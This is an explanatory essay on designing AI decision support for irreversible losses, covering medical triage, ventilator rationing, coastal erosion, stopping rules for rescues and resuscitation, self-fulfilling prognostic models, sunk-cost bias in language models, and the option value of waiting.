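# Designing AI Decision Support for Irreversible Loss and Triage

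## What changes when a loss can no longer be prevented

In AI decision support, an AI system (an "AI adviser") forecasts, ranks or recommends, and a person or institution makes the decision. Much of this work aims to prevent harm. For example, a flood model can warn people in time for them to leave. Other decisions come after prevention has failed, when some harm is unavoidable. These decisions can still affect how much harm there is and who suffers it.

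Medicine has two centuries of practice with decisions about losses that can no longer be prevented. Climate policy took up such decisions later, under the name "loss and damage". The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI, 2016) described loss and damage as the harm that remains when climate impacts exceed the limits of adaptation. In Article 8 of the Paris Agreement, governments recognised the importance of "averting, minimizing and addressing" it, where "addressing" covers harm that was not averted.

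### Three cases

If an explosion wounds dozens of people and there are two ambulance crews at the site, it can count as a mass-casualty incident. *Development and validation of SALT Triage method* quotes the World Health Organization's definition, which requires only that casualties exceed local medical resources and sets no minimum number of victims. The crews have to practise triage, which means sorting people or things by which get scarce help first and which get none for now.

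In 1812, Napoleon's surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey wrote down an early rule that the most dangerously wounded should be treated first, whatever their rank. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) recounts that in 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued for deferring treatment of both the lightly wounded and those who would probably die anyway. The word "triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and *The Development of Triage* (Slawson, 2016) traces its first known medical use to the French in the First World War.

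Today's crews often use coloured tags. In the scheme the World Medical Association recommended, red marks people whose lives are in immediate danger but who can be saved, yellow those who need urgent care but can wait a while, and green those with minor injuries. Black, or "expectant", marks people whose injuries exceed what the available help can treat. A responder using START, which a Californian hospital developed for people with minimal training, checks breathing, circulation and mental state in 30 seconds or less.

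In March 2020, hospitals in Lombardy had too few ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients whose lungs are failing. A patient with severe COVID-19 pneumonia could need one for weeks, so each machine stayed in use while new patients arrived. On 6 March, the Italian society of intensive-care doctors issued recommendations for choosing among patients. Vergano, Bertolini and colleagues (2020) summarised them in *Clinical ethics recommendations for the allocation of intensive care treatments*. Piazza (2020) wrote in *Saving Limited Resources During Covid-19 Pandemic* that the shortages made it inevitable that doctors would have to choose among patients, and that they often faced this choice alone.

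Tower Circle Road is a street by the beach in Buxton, a village on North Carolina's Outer Banks. According to Dare County's *Beach Erosion*, 31 empty houses collapsed in Buxton and nearby Rodanthe between May 2020 and February 2026. Eleven of them stood on Tower Circle Road and fell between 16 September 2025 and 2 February 2026. *Outer Banks village makes bid to save houses from the sea* (Richards, 2026) reports that the beach loses 10 to 15 feet a year. Another house on that coast fell in June 2026, and NPR's *People's houses are collapsing into the ocean* (2026) cites a National Park Service estimate that erosion and rising seas put more than 100 homes at risk in the next decade.

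A responder has seconds for each casualty. The owners on Tower Circle Road could watch the beach narrow for years.

### Lost to physics, or lost for want of means

An irreversible loss is one that no later action can undo without unacceptable expense or harm. A death is clearly irreversible. A house is a less clear case, because someone can build another, and US federal flood insurance pays up to $250,000 for the structure and $100,000 for the contents. But no payment can bring back the ground the house stood on or a particular house, such as the bungalow that one Buxton resident's grandfather built in 1976.

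The words "at any acceptable cost" matter because a loss can be physically preventable but unaffordable. Engineers could rebuild Rodanthe's beach, but Dare County estimates that this would cost about $40 million for a village of fewer than 1,000 residents, and new sand typically lasts about five years. The county applied for a federal grant in 2024 and did not get it. Rodanthe's houses therefore can't be saved on the current budget, though a larger one would save some of them for a while.

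A black triage tag also depends on both the patient's condition and the resources available. The World Medical Association's wording covers people who cannot be saved "in the specific circumstances of time and place". A burned patient whom a responder rightly tags black at the roadside might survive in a hospital with a free burns bed. An AI adviser that reports "cannot be saved" should therefore state which resources it assumed, and the label should change when more ambulances arrive.

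### From preventing loss to sharing it out

Once some loss is certain, planners can no longer judge a plan by whether anyone comes to harm, because someone will be harmed under every plan. *Assessment of Knowledge Retention in Military Personnel After Training Courses* describes the usual change in aim, from "doing the best for everyone" in everyday emergency care to "doing the best for the most" in a disaster. This formula is incomplete because two plans can lead to the same number of deaths among different people, so planners have to consider who would die as well as how many.

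Doing nothing also becomes a choice that harms some patients. For *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (2023), Butler, Wightman and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians, most of them doctors, during the second year of the pandemic. One, from Idaho, described a triage committee that never met. Beds went to whoever came first or was "lucky enough to get that first phone call in". Nobody had chosen that rule, but it still determined who got a bed. The Italian society had advised against first come, first served because, when intensive care is full, the rule shuts out many patients whom doctors could have cured.

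On the coast, doing nothing also leads to losses. The federal insurer pays only after a house collapses, and moving a house inland costs about a quarter of a million dollars, so many owners wait. One told NPR that he would have his stranded house torn down "tomorrow" if the insurer would settle. Meanwhile, the Park Service collected more than 480 tons of house debris in 18 months, and one Buxton house lurched sideways into its neighbour. An AI adviser that lists only active options leaves out these losses. It should include "do nothing" as an option, with a forecast of who would lose what.

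A good decision can also end terribly. Suppose a surgeon has two hours before more help arrives and five casualties who will die if untreated. One needs the full two hours and would then have a 60% chance of living. The other four need half an hour each and would then have a 50% chance each. Operating on the one saves 0.6 lives on average and operating on the four saves 2, so the four should go first if the aim is to save the most lives. But if their fates are independent, there is a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) that all four die. Five people would then be dead, including one who would probably have lived if treated first, even though the surgeon chose correctly given what was known.

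The World Medical Association took the same position in its *WMA Statement on Medical Ethics in the Event of Disasters*, since archived. It held that a decision not to treat someone because of the priorities of a disaster is not an ethical or medical failure when the intention is to save the most people. The argument is sound but easy to abuse, because anyone can blame a bad decision on bad luck afterwards. An AI adviser's forecasts and reasons therefore need to be recorded before the outcome is known, so that evaluators can compare many forecasts with their results rather than argue over one death.

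Finally, the people who bear the loss are owed reasons. Patients ordinarily consent to what doctors do to them, but Iserson and Moskop point out that a triage officer assigns patients to categories without consulting them and gives up the doctor's usual loyalty to the individual patient. An explanation is a poor substitute for consent, but it may be all that doctors can still offer. Vergano and colleagues asked doctors to justify, communicate and document each refusal of intensive care under a treatment limit, to tell patients that the measures were extraordinary, and to provide palliative care whenever they withheld or withdrew life support. If an AI adviser outputs only a score, the doctor has very little to tell the family.

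### The change is usually partial

Efforts to prevent losses can continue after some losses have become unavoidable. According to *The Italian document*, Italy had 5,179 intensive-care beds at the start of the pandemic and 8,765 by December 2020, so the country was adding beds in the same year that its doctors were working out whom to refuse. Vergano and colleagues consider rationing justifiable only if hospitals and authorities have already tried to add resources and have looked into transferring patients elsewhere. Strain can also vary between hospitals in the same disaster. *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* examines an explosion after which the difficulty facing four receiving hospitals ranged from low to extreme.

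On one beach in Buxton in spring 2026, some owners were moving their houses inland, other houses stood condemned with their septic tanks exposed, and the county was spending $50 million on new sand. The county manager told Richards that the sand and a repaired groin (a barrier that juts into the sea to trap sand) probably would not stop further collapses. A coastal scientist called such measures "just buying time", which may be worth the money if people use the time to move. Most of the state's shore is in much better shape. ABC News' *10 homes have collapsed into the Carolina surf* cites an official count of 750 structures at risk among nearly 8,800 on the oceanfront.

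An AI adviser should keep a separate status for each patient or house and be able to change it in either direction. Medical triage already works this way. The World Medical Association wanted the official in charge to reassess casualties regularly, since they change category, and the Italian doctors treated every intensive-care admission as a trial to review daily. If a single "crisis mode" covered a whole hospital or coastline, staff would be more likely to give up on people they could still save. That mode might also never be activated, even during a crisis. One Minnesota clinician told Butler and colleagues, "Almost nobody has been in [an official] crisis, but we've been in crisis."

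### Deep uncertainty

Some of these choices involve ordinary uncertainty, where the odds are roughly known. For example, a hospital with years of records can estimate how patients of a certain kind fare on a ventilator. Other choices involve deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines as a situation where experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes.

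Buxton has all of these at once. Several residents blame the collapses on the decay of three groins that the US Navy built around 1970, and want all three back. The scientist whom Richards interviewed disputes their model of the erosion, arguing that groins slow it at best, since the government still had to move the village's lighthouse away from the sea after the groins had worked for three decades. Projections of sea-level rise on this coast by 2050 range from 15 to 22 inches, and nobody can say which storms will come. Groins also deprive the beach further along of sand, so people who value the wildlife habitat there want to keep the state's ban on such structures. More data might settle the dispute about how well groins work, but not the conflict between protecting the village and protecting the habitat.

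Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that prediction-based advice can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under such conditions, and treats expert knowledge as one input to decisions that depend on values. A confident date for the loss of each house on Tower Circle Road would seem helpful to the owners, but if an AI system based those dates on one side's theory of the groins, it would be taking that side without telling anyone.

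### Forecast, rank, recommend

An AI adviser can do three jobs, and they differ in how much of the decision they absorb.

| Job | Casualty scene | Ventilators | Eroding street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Chance that a casualty survives an hour without surgery | Chance that a patient recovers on a ventilator | Year in which the sea reaches each house |
| Rank | Order of evacuation | Order of claim on the next free machine | Order in which houses get money to move |
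| Recommend | Send both ambulances to these four people | Start ventilation and review it daily | Buy out the front row and spend no more on sand |

Every forecast depends on a choice about what to predict. The Italian recommendations gave weight to both the probability of survival and life expectancy. A 50-year-old and an 80-year-old may have similar chances of leaving hospital alive but very different numbers of years ahead of them, so whether a model treats them alike depends on which quantity it predicts. Turning a probability into a label such as "expectant" also requires a cut-off, which depends on which mistake is worse. Under-triage ranks a case as less urgent than it is, and that person may die waiting. Over-triage ranks a case as more urgent than it is, which, as *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* explains, uses up resources and delays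 care for others. That study's algorithm goes directly from forecast to rank by simulating the expected course of each trauma patient and ordering the patients accordingly.

Ranking cases requires a goal as well as facts. When the first penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, US military doctors gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea ahead of soldiers with infected wounds, because those with gonorrhoea could return to duty. A doctor with the same medical facts who aimed to save lives might well have reversed the order. Iserson and Moskop contrast saving lives with returning soldiers to combat to show that triage systems differ in what they are designed to maximise. An AI adviser's ranking also depends on a goal, even if its developers never wrote one down.

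To recommend an action, a system must also settle which options to consider, how much a benefit may cost and who should pay. The Park Service bought two threatened houses in Rodanthe in 2023 for $700,000 and spent $72,500 demolishing them. Dare County's manager has ruled out buying houses with county taxpayers' money. A system that recommends a buyout takes a position on a political question, and so does one that never mentions buyouts. Recommendations are also the easiest output to follow without thinking, and people under pressure spend little time thinking. A Minnesota clinician told Butler and colleagues about two patients waiting for one long-term care bed. Deciding alone and in the moment, the clinician chose the patient who was about 50 over the one who was 80, and recalled that "there wasn't a ton of thought".

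Forecasting can still be unsafe, and recommending is sometimes appropriate. A doctor with 30 seconds to decide may need a recommendation, though a town council with two years probably does not. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn plain-language accounts of two planning problems, lake pollution and an electricity market, into working computer models, and got acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction. They consider language models better suited to aiding decisions than to planning alone, because the output is unreliable over long chains of steps. Better models may overcome that limitation, but the decisions would still involve value judgments, and the people who lose out need to be able to hold someone accountable for them.

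The design work follows the order in which the problems arise. Someone first has to recognise that prevention has failed, preferably by using a stopping rule, a condition set in advance for ending prevention or rescue efforts. The next problem is when to take irreversible steps, such as demolishing a house or withdrawing a ventilator. The people in charge then set priorities using principles of allocation they can defend in public, and developers have to make the system follow those principles. Where the probabilities are unknown, planners use methods such as robust decision making, which looks for a plan that does tolerably well across many possible futures. The system then has to present its advice in a form that a tired doctor or a divided council can use and question. Developers need to test the whole system before anyone relies on it and keep testing it while it is in use.

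## Deciding that prevention has failed

People trying to prevent a loss, such as a rescue crew, may persist with an effort that was never going to work or abandon one that would have succeeded. An AI adviser can estimate the chance that continuing will succeed, but someone still has to decide how low that chance must fall before the effort ends. That threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be.

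### The threshold

Let p be the chance that continuing will succeed. A crew that continues makes the first mistake with probability 1 − p, and a crew that stops makes the second with probability p. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

p × (cost of stopping wrongly) < (1 − p) × (cost of persisting wrongly).

Rearranged, this gives a stopping rule: stop when

p < (cost of persisting wrongly) / (cost of persisting wrongly + cost of stopping wrongly).

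Suppose a rescue service judges that abandoning someone who could have lived is nine times as bad as continuing a hopeless rescue. The threshold for stopping is then a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of survival. At a ratio of 99:1, it is 1%.

Scarcity raises the threshold for persisting, because a crew that stays with one casualty may lose another. Suppose a saved life is worth 10 units and an attempt uses 1 unit of effort. Persisting wrongly wastes 1 unit and stopping wrongly loses 9 (the life minus the effort saved), so the ratio is 9:1 as before and the threshold is 10%. Now suppose a second casualty will die unless the same crew leaves at once, and has a 30% chance of survival if it does. The crew will spend its unit of effort either way, so staying gives up only the second casualty's chance, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. Persisting wrongly now loses 3 units, stopping wrongly loses 10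 − 3 = 7, and the threshold rises to 30%. The crew should therefore go to the casualty with the better chance. An adviser needs data on who else is waiting, because the same threshold can't be right both on a quiet night and in a disaster.

Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, derive the same kind of threshold for medical treatment and point out that a better forecast is useless unless it moves the case across the threshold. With a 10% threshold, correcting an estimate from 3% to 5% changes nothing, while correcting it from 9% to 12% reverses the decision. They also argue that people can rarely put exact numbers on the harms involved, which makes calculated answers fragile near the threshold. An adviser can therefore try a range of ratios. Ratios from 4:1 to 19:1 give thresholds from 20% down to 5%. A forecast of 2% then means stopping under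 every ratio, but at 12% the decision depends on which ratio is used, and the people in charge have to settle that disagreement about values because more computation can't.

### Stopping resuscitation

In Europe, about 8% of the people whom ambulance crews try to resuscitate after a cardiac arrest leave hospital alive. Many ambulance services give crews a termination-of-resuscitation rule for deciding when to stop. The basic life support rule, as Husain, Chalek and colleagues (2025) state it in *Validation of the Termination of Resuscitation Rules in Detroit*, covers adults whose arrest did not result from injury. Under this rule, a crew should stop if it did not witness the arrest, gave no electric shocks and never restored a pulse. The "universal" rule uses the same three criteria but also applies to crews with advanced training.

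*Termination of Resuscitation Rules and Survival Among Patients With Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Smyth, Gunson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 studies covering 1.1 million cases. In most, researchers applied a rule to past cases and checked who had lived. The table gives the pooled estimates per 1,000 resuscitation attempts when 8% of patients survive. The advanced life support rule is stricter and, among other things, requires crews to continue if a bystander had already started resuscitation.

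| Advice and outcome | Universal rule | Advanced life support rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stop; patient dies | 574 | 236 |
| Stop; patient could have lived | 10 | 3 |
| Continue; patient dies | 346 | 684 |
| Continue; patient lives | 70 | 77 |

The universal rule's 10 missed survivors are 1% of all attempts, but about one in eight of the people who could have survived. The figure to compare with the threshold is 1.7%, or 10 of the 584 patients for whom the rule advised stopping, because that is the chance of survival for the patient in front of the crew.

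The universal rule makes sense only if a missed survivor is less than about 57 times as bad as a futile journey to hospital (the break-even ratio is 574 to 10). It therefore passes easily at a ratio of 9:1 but fails at 99:1, which corresponds to the 1% chance of survival that some writers treat as the limit of futility. The European Resuscitation Council has argued that even success rates below 1% justify an attempt. Moving to the stricter rule would save 7 more people per 1,000 attempts but add 338 futile journeys, or about 48 per life saved. A service that picks one of these rules is also deciding how to weigh missed survivors against futile journeys, and it should know what weighting it has chosen.

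Money alone is a weak reason to stop. According to British figures cited by Smyth and colleagues, a patient who dies after transport costs about £396 more than one who dies at the scene, so avoiding 57 journeys saves less than £23,000. There are stronger reasons to stop. Futile journeys take up emergency department capacity, ambulances crash more often than similar vehicles, and patients moved during resuscitation survive less often than those treated at the scene.

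These error rates also go out of date. If treatment improved and 12% of patients survived, the same universal rule would miss 15 survivors per 1,000 patients instead of 10. In England, which has about 2,700 survivors in total, it would miss about 170 more a year. The review rates all of this evidence as very low certainty. The confidence interval for the 10 missed survivors runs from 5 to 15, so the range for the break-even ratio is also wide.

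Inputs must be lawful to use as well as accurate. Two of the rules in the review use the patient's age, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that the Equality Act would bar British ambulance services from adopting them.

### Suspending a search at sea

Search planners at sea have to estimate the condition of someone they can't find, whereas a cardiac arrest rule uses three facts about a patient the crew can see. The US Coast Guard carried out nearly 3,000 searches a year for people in the water or on rafts and disabled boats, and suspended about 750 of them without finding the person (Xu, Amin and Santee, *Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA)*, 2008). Their software, which an army laboratory built for the Coast Guard, estimates how long someone in these conditions can survive.

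The planner enters ten items, including water and air temperature, wind, the person's height, weight and body fat, their clothing and how deep in the water they are. The program represents the body as six cylinders (head, torso, arms, hands, legs and feet), each with layers of core, muscle, fat and skin, and calculates how fast they lose heat and water. It reports a "functional time", which ends when core temperature reaches 34°C and the person can no longer help themselves. Survival time ends when core temperature reaches 30°C or the person has lost water equal to 20% of their body weight. Simulations stop at 80 hours in the water and 240 hours in the air. A result of "80 hours" means the simulated body had not reached either survival limit when the simulation stopped, and the Coast Guard knew of at least one person who had survived for 89 hours.

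Xu and colleagues compared the program's predictions with the survival times of ten real victims of known height and weight, and described the predictions as either very close to the observed times or longer. But after a dive boat capsized off Guaymas, Mexico, one man swam for 35 hours to get help, longer than the 32.1 hours the program predicted he would survive. Another lived for 14 hours, against a predicted 13.1. The program overestimated survival on a lake in Maine, where two people died within about two hours, against a predicted four to five. Ten cases are far too few to estimate how often a search that ended at the predicted time would abandon someone who was still alive.

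Uncertainty about inputs such as clothing matters even more. For an average American man in 7°C water, the program predicts survival for 7.5 hours in a swimsuit and 25.1 hours in an insulated dry suit. For this reason, Xu and colleagues tell planners to run best and worst cases, and state that the tool "cannot be used as the primary basis" for search decisions. The body temperature that counts as death is also a judgment. The Canadian model the Coast Guard then used set it at 28°C, and experts who reviewed the new tools discussed lowering it to 25°C, which would have lengthened every prediction.

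Turner, Lewandowski and colleagues (2009), in *Recommendations for the U.S. Coast Guard Survival Prediction Tool*, interviewed controllers in several districts and found that they commonly handled uncertainty by adding 50% or 100% to the predicted survival time. Some also extended searches because of press attention or requests from public figures, although they reported that the extra time did not noticeably improve their success. Adding a margin is a reasonable response to a model one doesn't trust, but the forecast then includes a hidden judgement about how much worse it is to stop too early than to search too long, which no one can examine. The margin also makes the estimate doubly cautious if the modellers already leaned towards long survival times. Turner and colleagues proposed displaying the probability of survival over time, with marks where it falls to 50% and 10%. They would count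 the tool a success if controllers stopped adding margins.

A search succeeds only if the person is alive and the searchers find them, so the survival probability is only part of p. If a man has a 30% chance of being alive and the next flight has a 30% chance of finding him, p is 9%, just below a 10% threshold, even though a 30% chance that he is alive sounds like a strong reason to fly. Scarcity also matters. Soundings' *The Coast Guard is constantly refining its crucial drift calculations* describes controllers who may have to move aircraft and boats from people who are probably dead to others who may still be alive.

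### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die. Doctors withdraw care from all of them, and all of them die. The model's recorded accuracy is 100%, even if 20 of the patients could have lived with continued treatment. If the threshold for continuing treatment is a 10% chance of success, the doctors should have continued, since the real chance was 20%, but they can't learn this from the record. If developers then retrain the model on that record, it will learn that such patients always die.

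*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* separates two effects mixed together in this example. The prediction changed the outcome for the 20, but changed only how the other 80 died. Both groups are a problem for anyone learning from the data, because they look the same afterward.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a plausible hypothetical case in which a hospital refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the model predicts a lower chance than that for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure, they stop getting ECMO and their survival gets worse. ECMO might then improve enough to save many of them, but the hospital would never find out.

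*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual checks can miss this kind of harm. In the paper's example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

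Suppose half the patients have slow tumours, and 60% of them live six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the other half, who have fast tumours, 40% live six months with radiotherapy and 20% without. When everyone got radiotherapy, the two groups' survival rates differed by 20 percentage points. Under the new policy, they differ by 40. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor. It rises from 0.60 to 0.71, while survival among patients with fast tumours halves.

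Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups. If the treatment helps everyone to some degree and doctors reserve it for patients with good forecasts, the AUC can't fall after the model comes into use. But some patients lose a useful treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, while some gain it if the hospital used to treat no one. The paper also shows that a model whose probabilities match outcomes both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes, so it was useless for deciding treatment. Accuracy can also fall because the model helped, as when a warning leads doctors to save a patient who would otherwise have died.

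The example also matters for the threshold formula, because it shows that a poor outlook doesn't always mean a small benefit from treatment. It does in cardiac arrest, where almost nobody survives without resuscitation. Elsewhere, p has to be the difference the effort makes, which requires forecasting the outcome with and without it.

The evidence on cardiac arrest has the same weakness, since several of the studies that Smyth and colleagues reviewed took place where crews were already stopping resuscitation early. The best remedy is to study places where the forecast could not affect the outcome. As Goto, Funada and colleagues (2022) explain in *Termination-of-resuscitation rule in the emergency department*, Japan forbids ambulance crews to stop resuscitation in the field, so researchers there can apply a field rule on paper to patients whom crews all kept treating on the way to hospital.

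Cases where crews ignore a rule's advice to stop resuscitation also help show whether the advice was right. In the one study in the review that tested a rule in routine practice, a Canadian trial, the basic life support rule recommended stopping for 586 patients. Crews took 198 of them to hospital anyway, and none survived. This is reassuring, but still compatible with a true survival rate of up to about 1.5%. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking for such cases in large datasets, and giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. But if doctors withdrew care from nearly everyone of a certain kind, giving those records less weight leaves hardly any evidence about such patients, and the adviser should report that the outcome is uncertain.

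### Persisting for the wrong reasons

People also carry on for too long. The threshold formula doesn't include money and effort already spent, but these strongly influence human decisions. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect, and they call the wider habit of putting more into a failing plan "escalation of commitment". Past effort does count as evidence, since half an hour of failed resuscitation should lower the estimate of p. That is a reason to stop, but someone influenced by sunk costs treats the time spent as a reason to go on.

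Evidence on whether language models show the same habit is mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 work by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even where the expected value favoured giving up. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) found a more complicated pattern in 6,500 trials of a classic investment task with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model, playing a finance executive, funded one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two.

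Acting alone, the model behaved better than people usually do. It gave the division it had first chosen an average of $14.4 million after good results and $4.7 million after bad ones. Human subjects in the original experiment put the most money into a failing choice when they were personally responsible for it, whereas the model put in slightly less when it was responsible. As an adviser to an executive who wanted to reinvest in a failing division, the model endorsed the plan in none of 500 trials. But it also endorsed only 12.6% of plans to move the money to the other division, so the first result may partly reflect a general tendency not to endorse plans.

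The results changed when the researchers altered the social setting. When two copies of the model discussed the decision, 46.2% of trials ended in escalation if one copy had the final say, and 99.2% did if the two were equals. The second figure may be unreliable, because the paper's average allocations for the two groups do not fit its average for all trials. In a last experiment, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for two decades, held stock options tied to it, and faced a divorce and a child's college fees. It gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget on average. The experiment had no comparison group without the personal story, and an executive with those options might favour the division out of self-interest. o4-mini dates from April 2025, and newer models may act differently. Still, developers can take the simple precaution of leaving out any role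 or backstory that gives the adviser a stake in past decisions.

An adviser with no past investment to defend may also lean towards action. Atkinson (2026), in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, calls this intervention bias. He gave GPT-4o, by now an old model, the records of 800 Open University students and asked what their advisers should do, with "no action" as one of the options. Eight weeks into the course, GPT-4o recommended intervening with 73% of the students, compared with about 30% under a benchmark rule that used their final results. When given a prompt written to correct the bias, the model recommended too few interventions.

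Atkinson trained small models to copy the benchmark's answers, so it is unsurprising that they matched it closely. The benchmark is open to dispute, because hindsight can't show which of the students who passed would have done better with help. Atkinson also works for a company that sells an alternative to language-model advisers. His most useful finding is that another language model, when used to grade the recommendations, gave high scores to fluent arguments for unnecessary action and did not detect the bias. A team that tests an adviser on stopping decisions therefore needs cases where the right answer is to stop or do nothing, and should score them separately against a fixed answer.

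A bias towards persisting cannot be relied on to cancel out premature stopping. Wasted effort shows up in budgets and tired crews, but when a stopping rule leads a team to give up on someone who could have been saved, the case is recorded as a correct prediction. An organisation that learns only from its own records will therefore tend to drift towards stopping too soon.

### Designing the decision to stop

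The forecast should be separate from the declaration that prevention has failed. An adviser might report a 4% chance of success, with a range of 2% to 7%, if one crew continues for another 20 minutes. A named person then compares that forecast with the agreed threshold and decides whether to declare the effort over. The controllers whom Turner and colleagues interviewed wanted a tool that would support their decision in this way without dominating it. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 037/26* (2026) also leaves the judgment with people. It has commanders make key search-and-rescue determinations on "the totality of the circumstances", and applies new training rules to the officials who can suspend a search. *Coast Guard begins modernizing search and rescue policy* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that a further revision is due later in the year. Officials can use this kind of discretion alongside a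 numerical threshold as long as they record the forecast, the decision and the reason for any difference. Those records of disagreement will later be some of the best evidence on whether the forecasts were right.

The people in charge should agree on the cost ratio, the acceptable inputs and who decides before they know who the victims are. Otherwise press attention or a call from a politician can shift the threshold for one family but not another. Agreeing in advance also lets them give a model the ratio explicitly, though the model may not follow it. They should also agree on how the threshold changes when resources run short, because they will have the least time to work it out then.

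Reassessment should happen on a schedule, because people absorbed in a rescue rarely choose a good moment to question it. The Italian doctors held daily reviews, and coastal planners do something similar when they tie the next step of a plan to a measured water level. At each review, it helps to ask whether anyone would start this effort now, given the current chance of success and the other demands on the crew. A fresh copy of the adviser can make the forecast from the facts alone, without the record of who argued for what, so that earlier decisions don't influence the answer.

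The decision to stop should be reversible wherever the situation allows. A crew that stops resuscitation can't resume an hour later, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before stopping. A search can restart, and the Coast Guard's formal term for ending one is "Active Search Suspended Pending Further Developments". Xu and colleagues note that some people have been rescued alive after a suspension. An adviser can make reopening easier by listing, at the moment of suspension, the facts that would change its forecast most. For the man in 7°C water, clothing would be first on the list. If his family calls ten hours later to say that his dry suit is missing from the garage, his predicted survival time goes from 7.5 hours to 25, and the search should resume.

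## Timing the steps that cannot be undone

Demolishing a house or withdrawing a ventilator from a patient who will die without it cannot be undone, whereas the Coast Guard can resume a suspended search. Before recommending an irreversible step, an AI adviser has to compare taking it now with waiting to learn more. In the 1970s, economists worked out how to make this comparison.

### What waiting is worth

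Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when it makes sense to develop land that nobody can later restore. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to logging. If they keep it, they can still log it once they know more about its value, but they can't undo logging if they later learn that the forest was worth keeping. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to reflect the options it destroys. A slightly higher average benefit is therefore not enough to justify logging.

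Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result the same year by studying a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Consider a street on an eroding coast. Its residents can leave now or stay for another decade, and the council has scored the outcomes in units that cover everything people gain or lose:

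- Leaving now is worth −2.
- Staying for the decade is worth +2, after which the sea proves slow or fast with equal chance.
- Staying on after that is worth +20 if the sea is slow and −30 if it is fast.
- Leaving after the decade costs 12.

If the council must make a final decision today, staying is worth 2 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−30) = −3, and leaving is better by 1. But if the council can wait and then choose, residents will stay if the sea rises slowly and leave if it rises quickly. Waiting is worth 2 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−12) = 6, so leaving now would be a mistake.

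The quasi-option value is the value of learning to someone who has kept the choice open. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing when one expects to learn, minus the value of postponing when one doesn't. A council that learned nothing in ten years would still have to go by the average. Staying on would be worth −5 and leaving −12, so it would stay, and postponing would be worth 2 − 5 = −3. The quasi-option value is therefore 6 − (−3) = 9. Leaving now has to beat staying for good by more than 9, and it does so by only 1. (Traeger's full rule adds the value of being able to act later without learning anything, which is zero here.)

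Irreversibility moves the threshold for acting, much as scarcity moves the threshold for ending a rescue. With these numbers, a council that must decide once and for all should leave if the chance of the sea rising fast is above 48%, while one that can wait and learn should leave now only if that chance is above 75%.

### What to pay for the option

Companies face the same problem when they decide whether to build a factory. Real options theory treats the chance to invest like a financial option, which is a right to buy something later at a set price without having to. Traeger credits a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck with popularizing this approach. In their terms, a company that invests irreversibly "kills" its option to wait for better information, and should count the lost option as part of the investment's cost.

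Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the gain from being able to choose now or later rather than now or never. The street's best now-or-never choice is to leave, at −2, so the option is worth 6 − (−2) = 8. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this measure and the quasi-option value were equivalent, but Traeger shows that they can differ. They differ by 1 here because leaving now is worth 1 more than staying for good.

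The figure of 8 is often more useful to a council because it is the most anyone should pay to keep the choice open. New sand that would hold the beach for the decade is worth buying at a cost of 5, but if it would cost 10, the residents should leave now. Buxton's new sand, which may only help temporarily, could be judged the same way.

Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that an investor should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the street example, deferring loses 1 and the information is worth 9, so under this rule it is better to wait.

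The value of waiting varies from case to case, and there are few good estimates of it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of the lost chance to learn more before deciding was over 75% of what they would pay on average. An adviser should therefore calculate the value of waiting for each case instead of adding a standard premium.

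### Why averages mislead

Some AI planners make the error that Henry identified. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that use a latent world model, which predicts the results of actions in a compressed form instead of as images. These planners usually score each plan by a single predicted future, which is an average of the possible ones because of how developers train the model. If a plan involves crossing thin ice, the prediction is somewhere between a safe crossing and a fall, so the planner never evaluates the fall itself.

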